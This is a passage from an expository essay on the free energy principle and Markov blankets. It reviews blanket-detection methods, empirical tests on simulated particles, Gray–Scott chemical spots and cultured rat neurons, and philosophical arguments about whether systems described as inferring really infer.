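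Much of the literature requires a blanket to consist of the same elements over time. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* rejects this requirement because it excludes a flame moving along a fuse, which burns new material at every moment, but allows any arbitrary stretch of the fuse to count as a thing. Beck and Ramstead propose instead to choose the blankets that give the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour.

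### An algorithm that looks for moving blankets

Searching through every possible blanket is hopeless for large systems, so Beck and Ramstead fit a statistical model to data. The input is a series of measurements of many small elements, such as the positions of particles or the temperatures along a fuse. For a single object, the model has two parts:

1. A few summary variables describe the environment, the boundary and the inside of the object. They change over time according to linear equations with noise, and the environment and the inside have no direct influence on each other.
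2. Each element has a label at each moment, which assigns it to the environment, the boundary or the inside. Its measurements depend only on the summary variables for that group. Labels can change, but an element cannot pass between the inside and the environment without first joining the boundary.

The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and the summary variables, and also updates the model's parameters. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each dataset and kept the run with the highest score. The score, negative variational free energy, rewards good fit and penalises complexity. This free energy is calculated for the scientist's model of the system, so it evaluates the scientist's beliefs.

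Beck and Ramstead first tried the algorithm on a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide. It most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the resting balls as the environment. The boundary, or Markov blanket, consisted of balls that briefly gained speed in a collision, so it was usually empty. In the second most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, and the moving balls were the environment on one side and the object on the other. A resting ball is therefore external in one solution and part of the blanket in the other. Beck and Ramstead note that people also see the cradle both ways.

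The burning fuse test used 200 simulated flames, each measured at 200 places and 800 points in time. The best solutions labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the reaction zone as its boundary, and these labels moved along the fuse with the fire. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object. Even in the best solutions, the flame's internal variable mostly tracked heat release, while the environment's variable tracked the flame's position.

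The third system was the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which a single point circles one of two regions and occasionally crosses to the other. The algorithm labelled the point as "object" near one region, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. These labels summarize the system's phases reasonably well. But because there is only one point, the object and the environment never exist at the same time, so it is hard to see what the object could be inferring.

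Finally, they simulated a soup of particles that forms something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. They allowed the algorithm up to eleven objects, and it used five: a disordered state, a simple and a complex membrane, and a disordered and a tight nucleus. Some of these are stages of the same structure, so the algorithm treated the nucleus as a different object once it had tightened.

The researcher still has to choose what to measure, the maximum number of objects, how many summary variables each object has, and how many "roles" elements with the same label can play. In the fuse example, the environment needed several roles because burned and unburned fuse behave differently. The equations for the summary variables are linear for convenience. In the general version of the model, the boundary influences which elements join or leave it, but Beck and Ramstead dropped this influence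 to make the calculations manageable.

The model also assumes blankets rather than testing for them, since no solution allows direct influence between inside and outside. Even this restriction does not quite guarantee a blanket, because a boundary variable may respond to both sides. The inside and outside are then not exactly independent given the boundary's path, as with the three-variable cell.

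Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that a blanket by itself indicates only one possible way to divide a system, and that choosing among blankets requires them to "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself". They claim no metaphysical significance for the labels, only that good ones help us predict and compress data. This is close to what Bruineberg and colleagues had asked for. Their method makes the choice of blanket less arbitrary, but the choice depends on how well the description serves an observer.

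### What "it infers" is relative to

Saying that a system infers its surroundings is a little like saying that a passenger is moving at 5 km/h. The speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but each answer is still right or wrong, and we can convert one into the other. Similarly, we can calculate all three beliefs about x₅ in the chain from the same density. They differ because each depends on which variables we choose, what we count as inside, and what we treat as known.

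Unlike a passenger, who has some speed in every frame of reference, x₃ does not encode beliefs under every choice of blanket. When x₄ is the blanket, x₃ helps to encode a belief about x₅. When x₂ is the blanket, x₃ is one of the states that x₁ encodes beliefs about. When x₂ and x₄ together form the blanket, x₃ is internal but encodes no belief. So the choice of blanket can determine whether a part of a system infers anything, as well as what it infers.

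## Has the claim been tested on real or simulated systems?

Once someone has chosen a Markov blanket, the claim that a particular system's internal states encode beliefs about its surroundings is specific enough to test. Friston and colleagues accept that no observation could refute the mathematics, but observations can show that a given cell or simulated particle does not meet the conditions the mathematics assumes.

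### What a test would have to measure

The most basic condition is that internal and external states are independent given the blanket states. To test this, researchers can record all three many times and check whether the internal states still help predict the external states once the blanket states are known. They have to choose the blanket before seeing the result, because trying many blankets may turn up one that passes by chance.

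A test also has to look for a synchronisation map. Da Costa and colleagues did this with simulated samples by averaging the internal and external states for each blanket state. A test needs both checks because x₃ in the five-variable chain can have a blanket but no map, and the one-way chain has a map even though it has no blanket.

Finally, the description in terms of beliefs has to make a prediction that could fail. Researchers would use one part of the data to work out what the internal states encode, then use that result to predict another part. The prediction has to be better than a simpler forecast that does not mention beliefs.

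Fitting a free energy to the data is not a prediction of this kind, because it works for almost any data and we therefore learn nothing from its success. Suppose we record the temperatures of a stone's core, its surface and the air. We can estimate the air temperature from the core temperature by regression, call the estimate the stone's belief, treat the surface temperature as the observation, and calculate F. F can also fall while the divergence between belief and posterior stays the same, because more probable surface readings lower the surprisal.

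### A simulated soup of particles

The "primordial soup" that Friston simulated in 2013 contains 128 particles, which he likened to large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" states that follow the chaotic Lorenz equations. Particles within a certain distance influence each other's electrochemical states. They repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other more weakly when their electrochemical states are in step. Another force pulls all of them towards the centre. Friston also picked a third of the particles at random and stopped them from influencing the electrochemical states of the others.

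After about 2,000 seconds of simulated time, the particles had formed a cluster in which they kept moving. To find a blanket, Friston listed which particles had come close enough to influence each other at any time in the last 256 seconds. He then took the eight most densely connected particles as internal and used the list to identify their blanket, as the previous section described. This left 38 particles in the blanket and 82 outside. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, with the active particles supporting the sensory ones, much as a cell's skeleton supports its membrane.

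Friston summarised the electrochemical activity of the internal particles over the last 512 seconds as 32 main patterns. For each external particle, he looked for the combination of patterns that best matched its movement. The particle farthest from the internal ones had the best match. Five of the 82 external particles matched better than any did in a control analysis with the external movements running backwards.

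He puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0005, but that is the chance of six or more such matches. The chance of five or more is about 0.003. Both figures are also calculated as if the 82 particles were independent, although they interact. The correlation is probably real, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks.

"Predict" is also a strong word for this result, because the patterns include internal activity from up to 16 seconds before and after each moment of movement. Friston notes that the internal fluctuations associated with the largest movement seem to begin before it, as they would if internal events modelled external ones. But they would also begin earlier if the internal particles had helped cause the movement, a question Friston raises himself.

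In a further experiment, he stopped the active, sensory or internal particles from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states. The cluster lost its structure each time, and he took this as evidence that the system normally maintains itself. A simpler explanation may be that, in the simulation, particles attract each other only when they are in step, and the intervention removed the influence that kept them in step.

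Friston inferred independence from the missing links in his list rather than measuring it, and the one-way chain shows that missing links do not guarantee independence. The list also covers only the second half of the 512 seconds, so some of the correlation could come from direct contact between internal and external particles in the first half. The soup therefore shows that internal states can correlate with distant external ones, which is the weakest of the three meanings of "infer" in the first section.

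### Chemical spots that divide

John Pearson measured independence directly in a preprint dated October 2026, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* He used the Gray–Scott model, which describes two chemicals that spread across a surface. When one unit of the substrate U meets two units of the activator V, it turns into a third unit of V. The concentrations u and v change as follows:

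∂u/∂t = D_u∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = D_v∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The terms with ∇² describe diffusion, and uv² is the rate of the reaction. F here is the rate at which fresh substrate arrives, not free energy, and F + k is the rate at which the activator disappears. With suitable settings, the activator forms round spots that grow, stretch and divide. The spots compete for substrate, and some disappear. Pearson considers the spots good candidates for having Markov blankets by Friston's criteria.

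For each spot, he used the average of v in its core as the internal state and the average in a ring just outside it as the external state. His blanket was the net flow of the two chemicals across the spot's boundary. One long simulation gave him 96,315 records of spots, and he checked the results against 2,500 shorter runs.

Across these records, the internal and external states have a correlation of −0.240, so a spot with more activator in its core tends to have less around it. Controlling for the flux weakens the correlation to −0.190. The shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, falls by 38%, from 0.058 to 0.036, whereas an exact blanket would reduce it to zero. In the shorter runs, it fell by 38 to 40%.

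Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information, which is zero only when two variables are completely independent.

| What the observer knows | Remaining dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

So knowing the flux increases the dependence between the inside and outside by about 73%. Pearson's explanation is that flux is a collider, a joint effect of two causes. Diffusion across a boundary depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides. Suppose that each side is high or low with equal probability, independently of the other, and that the flux is the difference between them. Before we know the flux, knowing the inside doesn't help us predict the outside. But if we know the flux is zero, both sides must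 be high or both low, so we can infer the outside exactly from the inside. On average, knowing the flux raises the dependence from zero to 0.35 nats. In the burglar alarm example, the power surge became relevant to the movement in the same way once the alarm had gone off.

Knowing the concentrations at the boundary, which are not a difference between two sides, does reduce the dependence, but only by about a fifth. Pearson still kept flux as his main blanket variable. Switching to whichever variable worked best would have been the kind of after-the-fact fitting that critics call the Markov blanket trick.

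He also checked whether crowding, the age of the spots or changes affecting the whole surface could explain the remaining correlation, and none did. When he outlined the spots by a different method, the linear result was weaker in some cases, but knowing the flux still raised the nonlinear dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

The spots came closer to meeting two of Friston's other requirements. They changed slowly, moving about 3% of their radius in the time the chemistry took to relax. But the strict form of this requirement is that the flux changes more slowly than the exterior, and it did not. Substrate flowed inwards and activator outwards for every spot. This resembles a division into sensory and active channels, but it follows almost automatically from defining a spot as a region rich in activator.

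### A thicker blanket

A blanket might need some thickness, so Pearson next added measurements from several rings outside the boundary. The dependence fell from 0.134 to 0.001 nats. But these rings were part of the region he was using as the exterior, so the added measurements already included most of the information about the external state.

He then separated the two by measuring the exterior only beyond a band of a given width. For comparison, he repeated this around disks of the same size where there was no spot. The spots have a radius of about 21 pixels, and values below zero are noise in the estimates.

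| Width of the band in pixels | 0 (flux only) | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Dependence for empty disks (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

A band about one spot radius thick therefore works very well as a blanket, which supports the view that approximate blankets are common where influences are short-range. But empty disks have blankets too, and theirs are thinner. The only result specific to the spots is that their dependence extends about 8 pixels further. If having a blanket were enough for inference, a patch of surface with no spot would also infer its surroundings.

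Pearson then constructed a free energy for the spots, much as for the stone above. The external state was the hidden cause, the flux was the observation, and regression on the internal state gave the belief. Averaged over 689 divisions, this free energy rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards. The divergence between belief and posterior had a median of only 0.010 nats, so the free energy was almost exactly the surprisal of the flux. A simpler measure that involves no beliefs, the squared difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, followed nearly the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. The model's equations already determine everything the spots do, and the free energy would look the same whether or not the spots were inferring anything.

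Pearson claims only that the thin blankets he tested at the boundary fail, not that the spots have no blanket. He measured averages instead of the full concentrations at every point. Averaging can only lose information, so if the averages are dependent given the flux, the full concentrations must be as well. But the full concentrations can be dependent even when the averages are not, so the near-zero result for the thick band applies only to the averages. He also tested only single moments, and a blanket over whole paths might behave differently. He studied one setting of the model, which has no noise, whereas the theory assumes noisy motion with a steady-state density. He did not test for a synchronisation map.

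The preprint has a single author, who says he used Anthropic's Claude extensively to run the analyses and draft the text, and that he checked all the results. His code is public, so others can repeat the work.

### Rat neurons in a dish

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested a prediction on living neurons. They grew cortical neurons from rat embryos on dishes with 64 electrodes and used 32 of them to stimulate the cells. Every second, a computer randomly set each of two hidden "sources" to on or off. Sixteen of the stimulating electrodes each copied source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25%, and the other 16 had these probabilities reversed. An electrode delivered a pulse when the source it copied was on. The neurons received only these pulses, which mixed the two sources.

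This task is easy for an observer who knows the mixing probabilities. If only source 1 is on, about 12 electrodes in the first group and 4 in the second deliver a pulse. That pattern favours "only source 1" over "only source 2" by about 43 million to one. The hard part is learning the mixing probabilities without observing the sources.

Each session was 256 seconds of stimulation followed by a rest, and the team repeated the same sequence of pulses for 100 sessions, or about 14 hours. They counted spikes 10 to 30 milliseconds after each pulse. Over the sessions, some electrodes came to record stronger responses when source 1 was on, and others when source 2 was on. A drug that blocks a common mechanism of synaptic change reduced this effect.

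Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo had already reported such selective responses in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015). In *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (2018), Isomura and Friston asked whether these responses were consistent with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The 2023 study went further with an attempt to predict how the neurons would learn.

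### From a model of neurons to a forecast

Isomura and colleagues modelled the neurons as two units, one for each source. A unit's activity x lies between 0 and 1 and settles where

ln[x / (1 − x)] = threshold term + sum of (connection strength × input)

Bayes' rule has the same form when we write it using odds, because the log posterior odds are the log prior odds plus the evidence. In the first section's cell, for example, the prior odds are even, so their logarithm is zero. A receptor that holds sugar adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, which gives a posterior probability of 0.8. We can therefore read a unit's activity as the probability that its source is on, its connection strengths as what it has learned about the mixing, and part of its threshold as the prior.

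The model also needs a rule for how connection strengths change with learning. Isomura and colleagues integrated the equation for activity to find a function that decreases as activity changes. They showed that this function has the form of a variational free energy, and assumed that changes in connection strength decrease it too. Under the resulting rule, the strength of the connection from an input to a unit comes to reflect how often that input is on when the unit is active.

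The team estimated the thresholds and the starting connection strengths from the first ten sessions. They then ran the model on the known pulses for sessions 11 to 100, without the recordings from those sessions. Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the team reports predicting more than 80% of the responses in session 100. The 4% is a squared error relative to the squared size of the strengths, so it corresponds to a typical error of up to 20%.

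Isomura and colleagues used averages over all 100 sessions, including the ones they were predicting, to sort the electrodes into those that responded more to source 1 and those that responded more to source 2. Much of the control data also came from the 2015 experiments. The main results do not compare the forecast with simply assuming that responses stayed as they were in session 10, which would be a useful baseline because every session used the same pulses. The forecast could still have failed, because the connections in a dish of neurons need not change as this rule requires.

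The theory also predicted that drugs that make the neurons much more or less excitable would disrupt learning. If the threshold acts as a prior, such drugs should act like a prior that the sources are on, or off, most of the time. In simulations, setting the prior to 0.8 or 0.2 instead of the correct 0.5 disrupted learning. In the dishes, a drug that raised excitability and another that lowered it also disrupted learning. This fits the theory, but it is a weak test, because many other accounts of learning would predict the same result.

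The team also calculated free energy from the recordings and found that it fell over the sessions. They calculated both the free energy and the connection strengths from the neurons' responses, and the free energy falls when those responses sort the pulse patterns more clearly by source. The fall is therefore largely another measure of the neurons' growing selectivity, so it adds less evidence than it seems to.

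### Does the forecast test the principle?

Isomura and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the free energy principle can arguably describe any biological data. Their own theory strengthens this objection. They argue that any network whose activity and learning both reduce the same cost function can be described as performing Bayesian inference, and a great many networks meet this condition. They answer that such a description must also predict new data.

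Forecasting is a good test of a model of a particular system, but it is harder to say what a successful forecast shows about the principle. If the forecast had failed, the team could have kept the principle and tried another model of the neurons, with a different free energy. The successful forecast does not require the language of beliefs either. The learning rule combines the familiar idea that connections grow stronger when both sides are active together with a term that keeps the connections in balance. Someone who had never heard of free energy could use the same equations and make the same forecast.

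The principle contributes one requirement here, that activity and learning reduce the same function. Once the team had an equation for activity, this requirement narrowed down the possible learning rules, and the rule they obtained worked well. That is evidence for a particular theory of how these neurons learn. Isomura draws a much broader conclusion in an article from RIKEN, his research institute, saying the results suggest that the principle is "the self-organizing principle of biological neural networks".

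Mayama, Akita and colleagues have since repeated part of the experiment in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025). They used the same pattern of stimulation in 27 experiments on 12 cultures, with far more electrodes. The neurons again became selective for the hidden sources, and free energy again fell. However, the researchers calculated free energy from the same kind of model and did not repeat the forecast of later sessions. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024) cites a follow-up by Isomura, Tanimoto and others that extends the approach to predicting how individual zebrafish learn.

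None of the work on cultures measured whether the neurons and the sources are independent given a blanket, but the apparatus more or less guarantees it if we treat the pulses as the blanket. The sources can affect the neurons only through the pulses, so someone who knows the whole sequence of pulses can learn nothing more about the sources from the neurons. The neurons cannot affect the sources, so the setup has no counterpart to the active states that are supposed to let a system change its surroundings.

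### How the studies compare

| Study | Independence given the blanket | Synchronisation map | Prediction that could fail | Who chose the blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friston, simulated soup | Assumed from missing links | Not tested, only a correlation | Internal activity matches external movement better than in a control | Friston, who set the number of internal particles and the influences that counted |
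| Pearson, chemical spots | Measured; fails at the boundary, nearly holds for a thick band | Not tested | Inside and outside are independent given the flux | Pearson, who used the boundary flux and later tried alternatives |
| Isomura and colleagues, rat neurons | Built into the apparatus | Not tested, but responses came to track the sources | Responses and connection strengths in sessions 11 to 100 | The experimenters, by controlling the pulses |
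| Mayama and colleagues, rat neurons | Built into the apparatus | Not tested, but responses came to track the sources | Selectivity rises and free energy falls | The experimenters, by controlling the pulses |

The study that measured independence found no sign of inference, and the study that forecast learning did so without measuring independence. We therefore can't tell from either result whether a system that satisfies the blanket condition also learns as the theory describes.

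Cultured neurons would be a good test system because the experimenter knows the hidden sources exactly. If the neurons' responses could change the sources, the culture would also have active states. Researchers could use half of the recordings to choose a blanket from among the neurons themselves and fit the model. They could then use the other half to check for independence and a synchronisation map, and to compare the model's forecast with one that doesn't use beliefs.

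## If a system can be described as inferring, does it infer?

In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens hung two pendulum clocks from the same beam and found that their pendulums came to swing in time with each other, because each pendulum slightly moved the beam, which nudged the other. Someone who can see only one clock can then tell where the other pendulum is. Friston has used these clocks to illustrate how two systems come to match across a Markov blanket, but hardly anyone would say that one clock infers what the other is doing.

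The mathematics is easier if we replace the clocks with two plain pendulums. Suppose they hang from a beam that can slide a little against a spring, and only random collisions with air molecules keep everything moving. Let η, b and μ be the sideways positions of the first bob, the beam and the second bob. In thermal equilibrium, and in suitable units, b has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Given b, η and μ are independent, each with a mean of b and a variance of 1.

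The beam is therefore an exact Markov blanket, and the synchronisation map takes the second bob's average position to the same position for the first. When the beam is at 2, the second bob averages 2, which encodes the exact posterior belief about η, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The pendulums satisfy the descriptive claim as fully as the cell did, so if they do not infer, inference must require more than fitting the description.

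### Taking the inference literally

In *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, Bruineberg distinguishes Helmholtzian, cybernetic and enactive interpretations of the free energy principle. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz thought of perception as unconscious inference, and Hohwy is among the philosophers who hold the Helmholtzian interpretation.

Hohwy (2017), in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, describes the brain as a model that makes predictions and reduces the errors in them. Someone who thinks a sound is coming from an approaching train will predict that the sound will get louder and then fade. If it does, she has inferred something about the sound's cause. A system that keeps its prediction errors low in the long run is likely to come close to the results of exact Bayesian inference. To do this, it needs access only to its own states and its sense organs.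 Hohwy counts this process as inference, and he counts action as inference too, because acting to make a prediction come true also reduces error.

This argument infers what kind of process is at work from its results, but results alone do not distinguish a brain from a pendulum, since the second bob's average position matches the Bayesian answer exactly. To distinguish them, Hohwy must rely on his further claim that the brain generates predictions at several levels and compares them with its input, which he supports by citing the brain's many backward connections. That claim is a hypothesis about brains and does not follow from their having a Markov blanket.

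*Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (Friston, Wiese and Hobson, 2020) looks for a link between physics and mind in two information geometries, which measure how much probability distributions differ. The intrinsic geometry compares distributions of the internal states at different times. The extrinsic geometry compares the beliefs about external states that the internal states encode.

If the second bob's average position moves from 0 to 1, the mean of the belief about the first bob also moves from 0 to 1, which is a divergence of 0.5. If the first pendulum were a quarter as long, its variance around the beam would be 0.25, and the same movement of the second bob would change the belief four times as much, a divergence of 2.

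Friston, Wiese and Hobson call their view Markovian monism. It holds that there is fundamentally only one type of thing and one type of irreducible property, and that if systems with Markov blankets have mental properties, they have them partly because of their blankets. They accept that the extrinsic geometry shows only that one *can* map internal states to beliefs. One can also say that a lectern believes the best way to persist is to do nothing, but that doesn't mean it has this belief. They still think the geometry gives a system computational properties, including probabilistic beliefs, so the pendulums would have them too.

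One proposal for distinguishing people from protozoa is to consider how long a system takes to settle into its steady state. A system whose state soon stops depending on where it started seems to act by reflex, whereas one that takes a long time to settle looks as if it is pursuing long-term plans. But a heavy pendulum in a near-vacuum also takes a long time to settle, so a system can settle slowly without planning.

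In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) argue that internal states can have semantic content, meaning that they can be about something. They start from two non-realist views, one that the content that matters for explaining behaviour is only mathematical, and the other that representations are useful fictions. They argue that even these views, combined with the free energy principle, lead to the kind of "aboutness" that realists want. They call their position, which is close to realism but not quite realist, "organism-centered fictionalism".

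They also say that an account of representation should fit the practice of cognitive science, allow representations to be wrong, assign definite contents to particular states, and explain content without presupposing it. Responding to something is not enough to represent it. Skin darkens in the sun, but we wouldn't normally say that a tan represents the weather.

The pendulums' states have little definite content. When the beam is at 2, both bobs average 2, so the second bob's average could be about either the first bob or the beam. We read it as a belief about the first bob only because we chose to call that bob external.

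### Treating the inference as a description

In *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) accept the free energy principle but reject its Helmholtzian interpretation. They understand free energy as a measure of how far an organism's internal dynamics are out of tune with its environment. They leave open whether "inference" is the best word for this tuning, and think applying it to *E. coli* stretches the word beyond its normal use.

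One of their arguments is that organisms have a different aim from scientists. A scientist whose prediction fails can revise her hypothesis. A person with a temperature of 39.8°C could likewise revise her expectation to match it, but she would not survive for long. She has to change her temperature instead, for example by going to a doctor. They conclude that the purpose of an organism's model is to keep the organism alive, not to represent the environment for its own sake.

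This shows that staying alive differs from testing hypotheses, but staying alive may still involve inference, since the doctor still has to work out what is wrong. More damagingly, Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld argue that the principle's notion of inference is too weak to support Helmholtz's theory. The pendulums support their argument, because they fully satisfy this weak notion.

Thomas van Es and Mel Andrews have also questioned whether describing an organism as inferring shows that it infers. In *Living models or life modelled?* (2020), van Es accuses proponents of confusing scientists' models with the systems being modelled. Andrews's *The math is not the territory* (2021) supports the view that the principle is a mathematical structure with no empirical content of its own. On this view, the pendulums pose no problem for the principle, because the description of them is accurate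 and the only remaining question is whether it is useful.

### Is the charge of confusing map and territory a mistake?

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the accusation is itself a fallacy. They distinguish the scientist's model, which is the joint probability density of the system and its surroundings, from the system's own model, which is the belief about external states that its internal states encode. The scientist thus has a map of a part of the territory that "behaves as if it were a map". They argue that no one has confused the two models, because they are different mathematical objects.

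This answers the charge that the mathematics is muddled. But the critics also ask whether the second model belongs to the system or only to the scientist's description of it. For the pendulums, we calculated both the joint density and the belief that the second bob encodes without learning whether a pendulum has a model of anything. Ramstead and colleagues largely concede this, writing that we "need not assume that the particle itself is literally performing inference" and that the issue is an "as if" description.

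The same paper also makes the stronger claim that anything estimating the parameters of a probability distribution is by definition performing a form of Bayesian inference. If we accept this definition, the pendulum does infer, and saying so doesn't confuse the map with the territory, but it also adds nothing to the statistics we already had.

Their other argument relies on the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for choosing the least biased probability distribution that fits what we know. If we know only that a quantity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, for example, the rule selects a Gaussian. They argue that a free energy model of a system's beliefs is equivalent to a maximum entropy model of its dynamics, and is therefore the best model we can have, given what we know. On this view, the distinction between the map (the model) and the territory (the system) becomes less clear.

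However, this argument concerns which description a scientist should choose. A maximum entropy model of a gas at a known temperature is optimal in the same sense, but we don't conclude that the gas has a model of its container. Ramstead and colleagues get from our best description of a system to a model that the system itself has by assuming that systems model their environments, which is what the critics doubt.

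They also mention the stricter idea that a physical process carries out a computation if some interpretation map makes the physical changes match the steps of the computation. Virgo and colleagues' consistency equation is a condition of this kind, but it can allow several interpretations of the same system, as it did for the counter and its two coins.

### A principle that applies to everything

One critic has compared the free energy principle with Hamiltonian mechanics, a general method for deriving a system's motion from its energy. Hamiltonian mechanics applies to stars, but it would be absurd to say that stars burn hydrogen because of it, since it also applies to atoms and pendulums, which burn nothing. The critic argues that it is equally wrong to say that an organism learns a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy.

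A very simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment would have no use for machinery for learning about its surroundings, so it presumably wouldn't have any. The free energy principle would still apply to it, as it does to anything else that keeps its form, so the principle cannot entail that organisms learn.

This argument seems right even if no such organism exists, because it requires only that the principle allow for one. The argument does not refute the descriptive claim, since we could still assign the organism a constant belief about its constant surroundings, as we could for the doorstop. But it means learning, planning and curiosity cannot follow from the principle alone.

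Defenders can point out that universal laws are often informative. The conservation of energy applies to everything, and it is informative because it rules out perpetual motion machines. But without further assumptions, the free energy principle seems to allow any behaviour compatible with an organism remaining intact.

A better reply is that the principle is meant to supply definitions. Every property once seemed to define a set, until the attempt to formalise set theory led to Russell's paradox. Formally defining "thing", "agent" and "belief" might similarly show whether our ideas about how matter can have beliefs are consistent. This is a good reason to work on the mathematics, but a definition under which pendulums have beliefs does not yet capture the ordinary idea of belief.

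The best reply distinguishes the principle from active inference. On this view, the principle concerns only beliefs about the present. Active inference adds the hypotheses that a system has beliefs about the future and that it selects actions to minimise the free energy it expects. These hypotheses could be false of a particular system, so we could learn something about it from them. This reply concedes the objection, because what we learn comes from the added hypotheses rather than the principle. The hypotheses also need to exclude some systems, but at least one defender is willing to call a thermostat an active inference agent.

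### When the environment infers the system

Either side of the blanket can count as the inside, as in the five-variable chain, so inference in this sense works in both directions. We can just as well interpret the first bob as encoding beliefs about the second. In the three-variable cell, if the average sugar level is 1 above normal, it encodes the belief that the enzyme's activity is 0.5 above normal.

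This symmetry remains when the blanket is divided into sensory and active states. If we swap inside with outside and sensory with active, so that the organism's active states become the environment's sensory states, the rules about what may influence what stay the same.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston accept the symmetry and consider it central to the theory. In their view, a particle's environment is also an agent that models the particle. Hohwy reaches a similar conclusion about Descartes's evil demon, who controls everything a person senses. The person can never rule out that such a demon exists. But when she tries to raise her arm, the demon has to provide the sensations of a raised arm, or her prediction errors will grow and she will eventually die. The demon must therefore infer her internal states and respond to them, and Hohwy compares the pair to Huygens's synchronized pendulum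 clocks.

A demon has a mind, so it's unsurprising that it makes inferences. Two systems can also infer things about each other without contradiction, as chess players do when each infers the other's plans. But if a sugar solution infers the cell in the same sense that the cell infers the sugar, this sense of "infer" can't explain how cells differ from sugar solutions.

In their path-based paper, Friston and colleagues restrict the stronger claims by distinguishing inert particles, which have no active states, from active particles, which do. Internal states are hidden behind the blanket, so a particle can show signs of inference only by acting. Nobody could observe whether an inert particle, such as the interior of a black hole, minimises free energy. Friston and colleagues argue that this rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because claims about minds can then apply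 only to active particles.

This is a limit on what we can observe, though, so an inert particle might infer without our knowing. Researchers often get around this limit, for example by recording the activity of neurons. The criterion for being active is also easy to meet. If we cut the beam in half and join the halves with a spring, the half holding the second pendulum counts as an active state, because the first pendulum does not affect it directly.

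A "strange" particle must also have active states that affect its internal states only through its sensory states. Its own actions are then among the hidden causes of what it senses. A person who had no feeling in her arm and had to watch it to know what it was doing would be in a similar position. Friston and colleagues write that strange particles look as if they infer their own actions, and suggest that such particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour.

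The second pendulum is not strange, because its half of the beam moves it directly. The condition can also break the symmetry, since the environment need not have the same arrangement. But a thermostat does have this arrangement. Its heater affects the switch only through the temperature at the sensor, and random fluctuations are small enough to ignore. The condition therefore excludes the pendulum but, as far as the pattern of influences goes, includes the thermostat, which few people would say infers its own actions.

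### What else inference might require

One reasonable requirement is that the belief depend on the evidence. The pendulums meet it because the second bob's average position follows the beam.

Inference might also require that the internal state would have been different if the outside had been different. Two accurate clocks on separate walls always agree, but if someone stops one, the other keeps running. Hohwy discusses this kind of test, in which we hold one of two matching things fixed and see whether the other changes. The pendulums pass it, because the beam and the second bob both average 2 when someone holds the first bob at 4, and −2 when she holds it at −4.

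A third requirement is that something must use the state. As Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito explain, one popular account of neural representation requires information in a form that the organism can use to guide its behaviour. The arms of Watt's governor are used in a similar way, since they control the valve. The second pendulum pushes on the beam, but nothing goes better or worse depending on whether those pushes suit the first pendulum's position. We could decide that the pendulums' task is to stay in time, but that would be our choice.

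The same account requires that the representation can be wrong, which is the hardest condition for the pendulums to meet. Suppose we attach the first pendulum to a lever that reverses the beam's motion, so that it averages −b instead of b. The second bob still averages b. If we interpret the second bob as before, then when the beam is at 2, it encodes the belief that the first bob is near 2, when that bob is really near −2. But the free energy principle takes its interpretation from the actual steady state, so the synchronisation map becomes multiplication by −1 and the encoded belief is correct again. This correction changes only our interpretation of the second pendulum, which behaves as it did before.

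A person who puts on glasses that shift everything to one side at first reaches to the wrong place, then gradually corrects the error herself. Hohwy's theory of content makes errors harder to identify, even for people. He suggests that the content of an internal state is its causal and statistical role, so that an arm is whatever tends to go up when friends are nearby. In the demon's world, part of the demon's machinery has that role, so a belief about an arm is true there as well.

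| System | Depends on evidence | Would have differed if the outside had | Something uses the state | Can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unconnected clocks | No | No | No | Only by an observer's standard |
| Coupled pendulums | Yes | Yes | No | Only by an observer's standard |
| Watt's governor | Yes | Yes | Yes, the valve | By its maker's standard |
| Person wearing the glasses | Yes | Yes | Yes, to guide her arm | Yes, and she can correct herself |

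Both requirements that the pendulums fail depend on the system needing to get something right. Natural selection may give a bacterium such a need. A cell whose receptors don't track the amount of sugar around it will find less food and leave fewer descendants, which gives us a reason to call the mismatch an error. So the case for saying that a bacterium infers is stronger than the case for a pendulum. But it depends on what the bacterium needs and how it evolved, and neither is part of the definition of a Markov blanket or a steady state.
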